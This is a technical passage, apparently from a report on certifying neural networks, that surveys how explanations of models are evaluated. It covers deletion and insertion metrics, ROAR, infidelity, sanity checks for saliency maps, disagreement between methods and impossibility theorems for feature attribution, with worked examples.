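Measures of explanations differ most in how closely they involve people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort them into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task with the people who do it, such as doctors making diagnoses. This directly measures whether the explanation serves its purpose, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing how much it helps with how much an explanation written by another person would. However, specialists' time is expensive, and the results may not apply to other tasks, since a heatmap that helps radiologists find tumours may not help a pilot.

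Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essential features of the real one. For example, to test which explanations people can absorb under time pressure, an experimenter can invent an abstract puzzle and control its difficulty. Researchers can afford larger groups this way, but success with the puzzle may not carry over to work in a hospital.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy for quality without involving people, as it does for all the RICC metrics. This is fast, and it suits methods that are too immature for trials or situations where experimenting on people would be unethical. However, a better score alone shows only that the proxy has improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or proxy used.

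Some researchers prefer to evaluate explanations without human participants. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects their arguments that user studies are hard to replicate, often depend on poorly paid crowd workers, and favour simple explanations close to what the participants expected. The last argument is sound when the aim is faithfulness, since people who cannot see inside a network cannot judge whether a heatmap describes it accurately, but it does not apply when the aim is to help someone make a decision.

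### Twelve properties and thirty metrics

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users.

Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Correctness is their name for faithfulness, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, compactness is the explanation's size, and coherence is agreement with what people already know or believe. The other seven are consistency, contrastivity, covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context and controllability. They warn against confusing coherence with correctness, a problem that also affects Zhao and colleagues' measure of agreement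 with a human.

Software now makes many of these scores easy to compute. Quantus is an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, and its page on the Python Package Index lists more than 30 metrics in six categories. Researchers have put the most effort into measuring faithfulness, and most tests of it remove part of the input and observe the output.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a test that did not depend on outlines drawn by people, since a network might recognise a cow by the grass around it. For their deletion metric, an engineer removes the pixels of an image in order of their importance in the heatmap, starting with the most important, until none are left. Along the way, the engineer records the probability that the network gives to its original answer, then plots it against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap is faithful,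 the probability should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve.

Suppose that a network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 and that two heatmaps rank the pixels differently:

| Share of pixels removed | Probability, heatmap A | Probability, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

To find the area, the engineer averages each pair of neighbouring values and multiplies by the width of the step:

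A: 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.25

B: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.15) = 0.525

Heatmap A is better by this measure. For the insertion metric, the engineer instead starts from an image with almost no information and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. If the probability under heatmap A rises from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.725.

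A pixel always has some colour, so "removing" it means choosing a replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval region onto a plain grey canvas could make a network classify the image as a balloon. They therefore began insertion from a heavily blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Other replacements are possible, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on which one is used.

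The two metrics can also rank methods differently. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, with DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, RISE did better than DeepLIFT on insertion (0.50 against 0.28) but worse on deletion (0.044 against 0.014). The insertion scores also varied widely between images, with spreads of 0.26 and 0.19.

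### Inputs that the network has never seen

A photograph with half of its pixels painted grey looks unlike anything in the training data. The network's output may change because the picture has lost important information or simply because it looks strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a network's accuracy can fall because its inputs are unfamiliar. They took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information a network needs, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

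Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. The researchers trained five networks for each setting to check that the results were stable.

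The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was worthless.

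On three collections of photographs, three common methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels: the plain gradient, which shows how strongly a tiny change in each pixel affects the output; integrated gradients, which adds up such effects along a path from a black image to the real one; and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine heatmaps from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

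One weakness of ROAR is that it tests retrained networks rather than the one the heatmaps explain. If two parts of an image carry the same information, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged even though the original network relied on it. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry a heatmap is, and finds the same bias in ROAD, a related metric. The most important weakness for certification is that ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, not an individual heatmap such as one a doctor is looking at.

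Another solution is to include the altered inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of input changes within a stated tolerance, and the model saw such changes in training. For a test that masks words, the second condition means training the model on masked text. The definition has the form of an engineering specification, including a place for a numerical limit. But a manufacturer would have to plan for it before training, and could not apply it to an ordinary finished network.

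Some explanation methods concentrate importance on a few words while others spread it over many, so a test that masks words according to their importance scores may remove more information under one method than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing methods.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

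Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, devised a stricter test that also uses the sizes of the numbers. If f is the model, x the input, Φ the list of attributions and I a change to the input, then

infidelity = average over I of [ I · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The first term, I · Φ, multiplies the change in each feature by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The second term is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so the best possible score is zero.

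A network might recognise a pedestrian equally well from the head or the legs, giving a probability of 0.9 when at least one is visible and 0.3 when both are hidden. Let a feature be 1 when that part of the body is visible and 0 when it is hidden. To predict every drop in probability perfectly, the attributions for the head and the legs would each have to be 0 but add up to 0.6, which is impossible. If the tester gives equal weight to hiding the head, the legs and both, the best attribution is 0.2 for each part. Every prediction is then wrong by 0.2, so the infidelity is 0.2² = 0.04.

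So the lowest achievable score depends on the network and the changes that the tester includes, as well as on the explanation. If the tester hides only one part at a time, the best attributions are 0 and 0, which get a perfect infidelity score although they imply that neither the head nor the legs matter. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that several well-known explanation methods are each optimal for a different choice of changes. They treat this as a strength, because an engineer can pick the changes that matter and derive the best explanation for them. But this also gives an authority reason for caution, because a developer could pick the changes that suit an existing explanation.

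Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for distance, and the tester chooses the radius r. Testers usually estimate the maximum by sampling nearby inputs. A low value means the explanation is stable, but an explanation that is the same for every input would score zero while conveying nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend lowering sensitivity only where infidelity falls too. Averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of the input can lower both. On images of handwritten digits, this reduced the sensitivity of gradient heatmaps from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

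### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests measure what a person has learned from an explanation. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different output. The experimenter can check the answers to both tests by running the model. Asking participants which of two explanations they find better is easier, but it measures preference.

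A forward test needs a comparison group that sees the same inputs without explanations, because people can often guess what a model will do. If a network is right 95% of the time on photographs of animals, a participant who can identify the animals but knows nothing about the network will predict about 95% of its outputs. The experimenter should therefore include many inputs that the network gets wrong. The explanation also must not give away the answer, for example in a caption.

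The score is the gain in accuracy, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. To see how certain such a score is, take the earlier example of 75% with explanations and 60% without, and suppose that each group makes 200 predictions. If the predictions are independent, the standard error of the 0.15 gain is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.046

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.24. The explanations almost certainly helped, but the benefit could be small or large. Several answers from one participant are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

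The result applies to the people who took part. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect expertise to change which explanations someone can use, because experts group details into larger units. A clinician, for example, may recognize several entries in a patient's record as one familiar disorder.

### Counting rules, questions and weights

If a model is simple by design, an engineer can measure its size instead. The usual measure for a list of "if–then" rules is the number of rules. For a linear model, it is the number of nonzero weights, since an input with a zero weight has no effect. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, it is the depth, meaning the greatest number of questions on any path.

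These counts are exact, and any two laboratories will agree on them, but it is less clear what they imply about understanding. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 end points, and a person could read them all. A tree of depth 20 still needs only 20 questions for each decision, but it may have more than a million end points, so a person could follow any one decision without grasping the whole. Counts of different things are also hard to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases), when a single prototype can contain far more information than a feature.

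Making a deep network smaller does not make it understandable. ResNet-50, the network in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, has about 25 million weights. If an engineer set 99% of them to zero, 250,000 would remain, and a person could not interpret any single one in isolation. Researchers therefore usually apply size measures to the explanation of a deep network, for example by counting the pixels that a heatmap highlights. A short explanation is easier to take in, but its length has no bearing on whether it is faithful.

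### Testing the metrics themselves

No one knows exactly which pixels matter to a deep network, so we can't check a faithfulness metric against the right answer. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, instead checked the reliability of such metrics, using methods psychologists apply to personality and intelligence tests. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

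Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to sort small colour images into ten classes, with 86% accuracy, and made heatmaps for 10,000 test images with four explanation methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. They scored every heatmap with three metrics. One removed the most important pixels first, as in the deletion test. Another removed the least important first, which should change the output little. The third changed single pixels and calculated the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the resulting drops in output. They ran each metric twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

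Their main statistic was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In this study, alpha measures how consistently a metric ranks the explanation methods from one image to the next. An alpha of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no more consistency than chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the metric that replaces the most important pixels with the average colour. The same metric scored 0.22 with random colours. The correlation metric never exceeded 0.18. Leaving out the edge detector, which the metrics ranked fairly consistently, lowered the best alpha to 0.37.

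The averages over all images were no more reassuring, because the best method depended on the order of removal and the replacement colour. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the best method was to multiply the gradient by the input. With random colours, it was SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution across many combinations of the others. When they removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector came out best. They suggest this is because the detector gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. An edge detector does not use the network, so a good score on this metric is poor evidence that a heatmap describes the network.

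Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one set of images, and they present the study as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the network is trained. That may produce better benchmarks, but it does not help an assessor who has to examine a network as delivered.

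Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, asked the same question on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset, including medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. For each explanation method, they tested whether metrics meant to measure the same quality ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. For three methods, all versions of SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases on image data. For four others, they agreed in only about 27%. One of those four was occlusion, the technique behind the RICC heatmaps.

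Metrics that agree with each other aren't necessarily accurate. LATEC's three complexity metrics rarely disagreed, yet they gave high complexity scores to some heatmaps that looked compact and tidy to Klein and colleagues. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one solid patch over a dog's face.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread of rankings as well as the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise advises reporting disagreements and not treating any single metric as authoritative. This is good practice for choosing between methods, but it gives an authority no rule to follow when half of the metrics favour a product's explanations and half do not.

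### Disagreement that better measurement cannot remove

Some of the conflict between criteria is not due to noise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity and two other common criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to explanations that pick out a set of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, so higher is better.

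The imaginary pedestrian network shows how this happens. Suppose it also uses the pavement. It gives a probability of 0.9 for the full image, 0.7 if the pavement is hidden, 0.7 for the head alone and 0.3 for the pavement alone. Hiding the head changes nothing, because the legs are still visible.

For the explanation "the head", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For "the pavement", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The head is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the pavement by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the head is nearly enough for recognition but not needed, while the pavement affects recognition but is far from enough.

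Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria and conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a heatmap does not come with an interpretation, so people have to choose one based on how they will use it. An engineer who wants to know what would make a car fail to detect a pedestrian needs something like comprehensiveness, while one who wants to know which cues are enough to trigger emergency braking needs sufficiency.

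Shanklin and colleagues take their worked example from American lending law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reporting the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open. A safety standard could narrow the choice of metric in the same way, but it would first have to specify who will use the explanation and for what.

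### Repeatability, thresholds and outcomes

Like the RICC ratios, the automatic measures are repeatable once a standard fixes every setting, including the replacement colour. But a count of failures in a reactor test gives a bound on the probability of failure on the next demand, and the automatic measures do not support that kind of prediction. The low alphas in Tomsett and colleagues' study mean that the best method on average may well not give the best heatmap for the next image. Simulatability scores vary with the participants, but ordinary statistics can express that uncertainty.

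None of the measures has a justified pass mark. Klein and colleagues compared ranks because they considered the raw scores meaningless on their own. For example, Yeh and colleagues measured an infidelity of 15.99 for gradient heatmaps on one set of photographs and 0.25 on another. Doubling both the model's output and the attributions would quadruple the infidelity score without making the explanation any worse. The closest thing to a threshold is the requirement that a heatmap at least beat a random ranking and an edge detector. This test is useful, since several popular methods failed it under ROAR, but passing it is a very low standard for a safety-critical product.

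Evidence that a better score goes with better human understanding is thin. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to tell birds from frogs by the picture and another to do it by a caption beside the picture. They showed 16 people the networks' decisions with four kinds of heatmap and asked which half of the image each network had used. People were right 88% of the time with the heatmap designed to minimise infidelity, and 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with the other three, listed from highest infidelity to lowest.

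Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that infidelity matches human judgement. But participants gave only 32 answers for each kind of heatmap, so the three lower figures correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, no better than chance. The successful heatmap also had an advantage, because the changes used to construct it hid exactly one half of the image or the other. The experiment shows that a heatmap built to answer a specific question can help people answer it, but not that lowering infidelity from 0.55 to 0.35 helps anyone. Participants only had to identify a cue, so the experiment also did not test whether heatmaps help people prevent accidents.

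## Can an explanation score well and still be false?

A heatmap can score well on a faithfulness metric without describing the network at all, as the edge detector did in Tomsett and colleagues' study. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps more directly by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the heatmap changed.

### The randomisation test

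In one version of the test, the experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. At each step, the experimenter makes a new heatmap for the same image and compares it with the original. Once every layer is random, the network can no longer recognise anything, so if the original heatmap showed what the network had learned, the new one should look very different.

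In another version, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has not learned to connect the look of a bird with the word "bird". If doctors' diagnoses were shuffled among CT scans in this way and the heatmaps stayed the same, the heatmaps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

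Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large network for ImageNet photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient heatmaps changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last layer that still records where things are in the image. But guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient and discards the negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the two methods' heatmaps together, also hardly changed.

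The results for integrated gradients depended on how the heatmaps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after the experimenters replaced the trained weights in several groups of layers with random ones, and the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar if they ignored whether each pixel's score was positive or negative. With the signs included, the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies its result by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a network with a single layer of random image filters can produce heatmaps that trace edges, because the pattern of active neurons changes where the image changes.

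Such a heatmap can mislead an assessor by confirming what people expect. A radiologist who sees a heatmap outline a tumour may conclude that the network has learned to find tumours. But if the method gives the same outline for an untrained network, the heatmap can't support that conclusion, and it can't reveal whether the network relies on a hospital's watermark instead. Randomising the weights needs no human judges or retraining, so an authority could reasonably ask to see each heatmap beside one from a randomised copy of the network.

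### Is the test itself sound?

The first reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), defended integrated gradients against an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), using the same images of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline must give every black pixel an attribution of zero. Two heatmaps with that many zeros in common will correlate strongly whatever the networks do. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the image by random numbers would produce. When they restored the signs of the attributions, it fell to zero. They did not claim that this made the method trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at pictures,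 where the signs are easily lost.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed earlier failures on these checks to the test images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct heatmap for a trained network and a meaningless one for a network with random weights may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the correct heatmap was known and differed from the one expected for a random network. In one task, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Its earlier failure may therefore have been due more to the images than to the method.

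*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the most damaging criticism of using the test as a score. It proves that random noise gets close to the best possible result, because two unrelated patches of noise have no similarity. A program that drew random dots without using the network would pass easily. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, which helps explain why they did so well.

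Binder and colleagues also found that randomising only the top layers' weights leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers and carry the old signal past the random weights. When they tested the methods by hiding important regions of the image instead, guided backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods that had done better under randomisation. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

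Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One of their versions averages heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Another randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder is the entropy of the attribution values, which is high when they are spread evenly over their range. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the original order. Every method responded somewhat to randomisation, but all scored poorly. In some settings, random attributions scored slightly higher than established methods. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both repairs, which ranged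 from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The randomization test is still useful as a minimum requirement. A heatmap that stays the same when all the weights are random is unsuitable for finding faults in a network, at least on the kind of image tested. Passing the test shows very little, because noise also passes and developers can design methods to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got existing methods to pass with a small change that makes the possible labels compete for each pixel.

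New methods still have problems with randomisation tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own methods ranked pixels almost identically (a correlation of about 1.00) before and after the network's last three layers were randomised, although the untouched lower layers may partly explain this. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, the result depended on how similarity was measured. After full randomisation, the network's built-in explanation map kept a similarity of 0.963 by one common measure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the image before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Heatmaps from RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, also looked nearly unchanged by the first measure, although their rankings had deteriorated. RISE had scored well when important parts of the image were removed, a result that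 *qZACH-ViT* advises treating with caution.

The problem extends to language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Other software describes each feature in words and scores the description. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained language models and models with random weights. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model, as Adebayo and colleagues did for images.

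### When explanations disagree

An assessor might hope to catch a false explanation by comparing it with one from another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often such explanations conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists minded if the methods differed on the most important features, their order or their signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

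Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose that two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and that each lists its three most important features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bankruptcy (−) | bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | salary (+) | debt (−) |
| 3 | debt (−) | age (+) |

The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only bankruptcy has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Both shared features have the same sign, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires both rank and sign to match, so it is 1/3. The other two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses.

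"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on models for tables, text and images. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the 11 most important words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It agreed closely with a version of SHAP (feature agreement 0.95) when both scored whole regions of the image. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, the correlation between them was 0.001.

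Some of the higher agreement scores are weaker evidence than they seem. One dataset, on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, has only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five from each explanation. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 5/7, or about 0.71.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Those who chose one often did so because they thought the method behind it had a better theory or a more recent paper, because the explanation matched their intuition, or because they always used that method for data in tables. Choosing by intuition is risky when the correct explanation is surprising, as it would have been for the pneumonia model.

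Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups and report them as 86%, or 12 of the 14 participants.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreement to two choices: how a method fills in the features it hides, and how it divides an effect that several features produce together. For the imaginary network that recognises a pedestrian from either the head or the legs, hiding one part at a time gives each an attribution of 0, while SHAP splits the joint effect of 0.6 equally, giving each 0.3. Both results are correct, but a user who reads either as "the importance of the head" will be misled. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds that,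 in flood detection from radar images, even a single method gives different attributions depending on the settings for hiding parts of the image.

The models themselves may also rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% none matched. An audit for sex discrimination could therefore flag one model and clear another that made the same decisions.

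*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If income and house price rise together, one good model may rely mainly on income and an equally good one mainly on house price. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features unranked. This matters little for a certified network whose weights never change, but a manufacturer that retrains the network can't assume that the old explanations still hold.

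### Explanations as an applicant's evidence

The errors described so far were unintentional, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also make a model's explanations misleading on purpose. An applicant for approval has an interest in the result and usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the examples. Even without deception, an applicant can try six methods and submit the one whose heatmaps look most sensible.

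An authority therefore has reason to give little weight to explanations that it cannot reproduce. It could name the method and settings in advance, choose the inputs itself and compute the explanations on the network that the manufacturer will ship. Agreement between several methods would not show that the explanations are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes such agreement a training objective, so a developer can increase it directly, whether or not the explanations become more accurate. If the safety claim is that a network ignores watermarks, the assessor should also change the watermarks and check whether the output changes.

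### One attribution, two behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to test behaviour directly. It examines methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties people often take as signs of quality.

A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a baseline:

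Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline may be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection of training examples. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ), it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own function were the whole model.

The user wants to know what the model would do if one feature changed a little and the others stayed the same, for example whether a higher income would help a loan application or whether a watermark affects the diagnosis.

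Imagine two networks that detect pedestrians, with a single feature, the brightness of the scene, running from 0 for black to 1 for glare. Network A gives the probability f(x) = x. Network B gives g(x) = 3x − 4 × max(0, x − 0.25), which rises steeply in dim light and then falls:

| Brightness | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
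| 0.5 (the input) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a brightness of 0.5, completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both networks. Yet a little more light helps network A and harms network B, which detects nothing in full glare. If each network also added the effects of other features, linearity would keep the brightness attribution at 0.5, so the larger model would be no easier to interpret.

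Now suppose that an engineer has a rule for raising an alarm when more light would be harmful, and that the rule uses only the attribution. If it raises the alarm with probability t when the attribution is 0.5, it must do so for both networks. It is right about network B with probability t and about network A with probability 1 − t. Sensitivity is the chance of an alarm when there is a danger, and specificity is the chance of silence when there is none, each taken for the worst case. So

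sensitivity + specificity ≤ t + (1 − t) = 1

A coin toss also gives 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no complete and linear method can do better at telling apart any two behaviours near the input, as long as the class of possible models is rich enough. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere, around the baseline, until the attribution takes any desired value. ReLU networks can be changed in this way because they can represent piecewise linear functions. A linear model can't, because its slope is the same everywhere, and its attributions do give the right answer.

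Defenders of SHAP can reply that this is a worst case and that ordinary training may never produce such awkward functions. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the effect was unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods because the experiment treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

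The theorem does not rule out answering narrower questions. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change in brightness, and it is 1 for network A and −1 for network B. For larger changes, the engineer can run the network. One run at a brightness of 0.6 is enough to tell A from B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such queries can come with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Any large effect must then extend over a range of inputs. If a random query hits that range with probability q, then n queries all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, the same formula reliability testing uses for the chance of n trials without a failure. In their example, a tester checks whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false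 alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a watermark but not for a whole photograph.

### Models that explain themselves

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposes avoiding the problem by building models that are interpretable from the start. It argues that explaining black boxes instead perpetuates bad practice and can cause serious harm. If a model is a short list of rules, the rules are the calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most developers never try to build an interpretable model, and that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box.

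Krishna and colleagues' results fit this view for tables of meaningful features. On the data about reoffending, logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, was right 84% of the time, the same as a neural network with four hidden layers. On a set of loan applications, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the network 70%. A developer who used the network would have had conflicting explanations and no gain in accuracy.

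The argument is harder to apply to images. Rudin includes computer vision among the possible applications, but a weight for a single pixel means little when a pedestrian may appear anywhere in the picture. Designers therefore make part of the calculation readable. The classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) is designed to show which patches of an image count towards its answer, and its maps change greatly when the weights are random. But the reason the network detected a wheel or a face in a patch is still hidden in millions of weights. Built-in maps also need checking, since the one in *qZACH-ViT* had mixed results.

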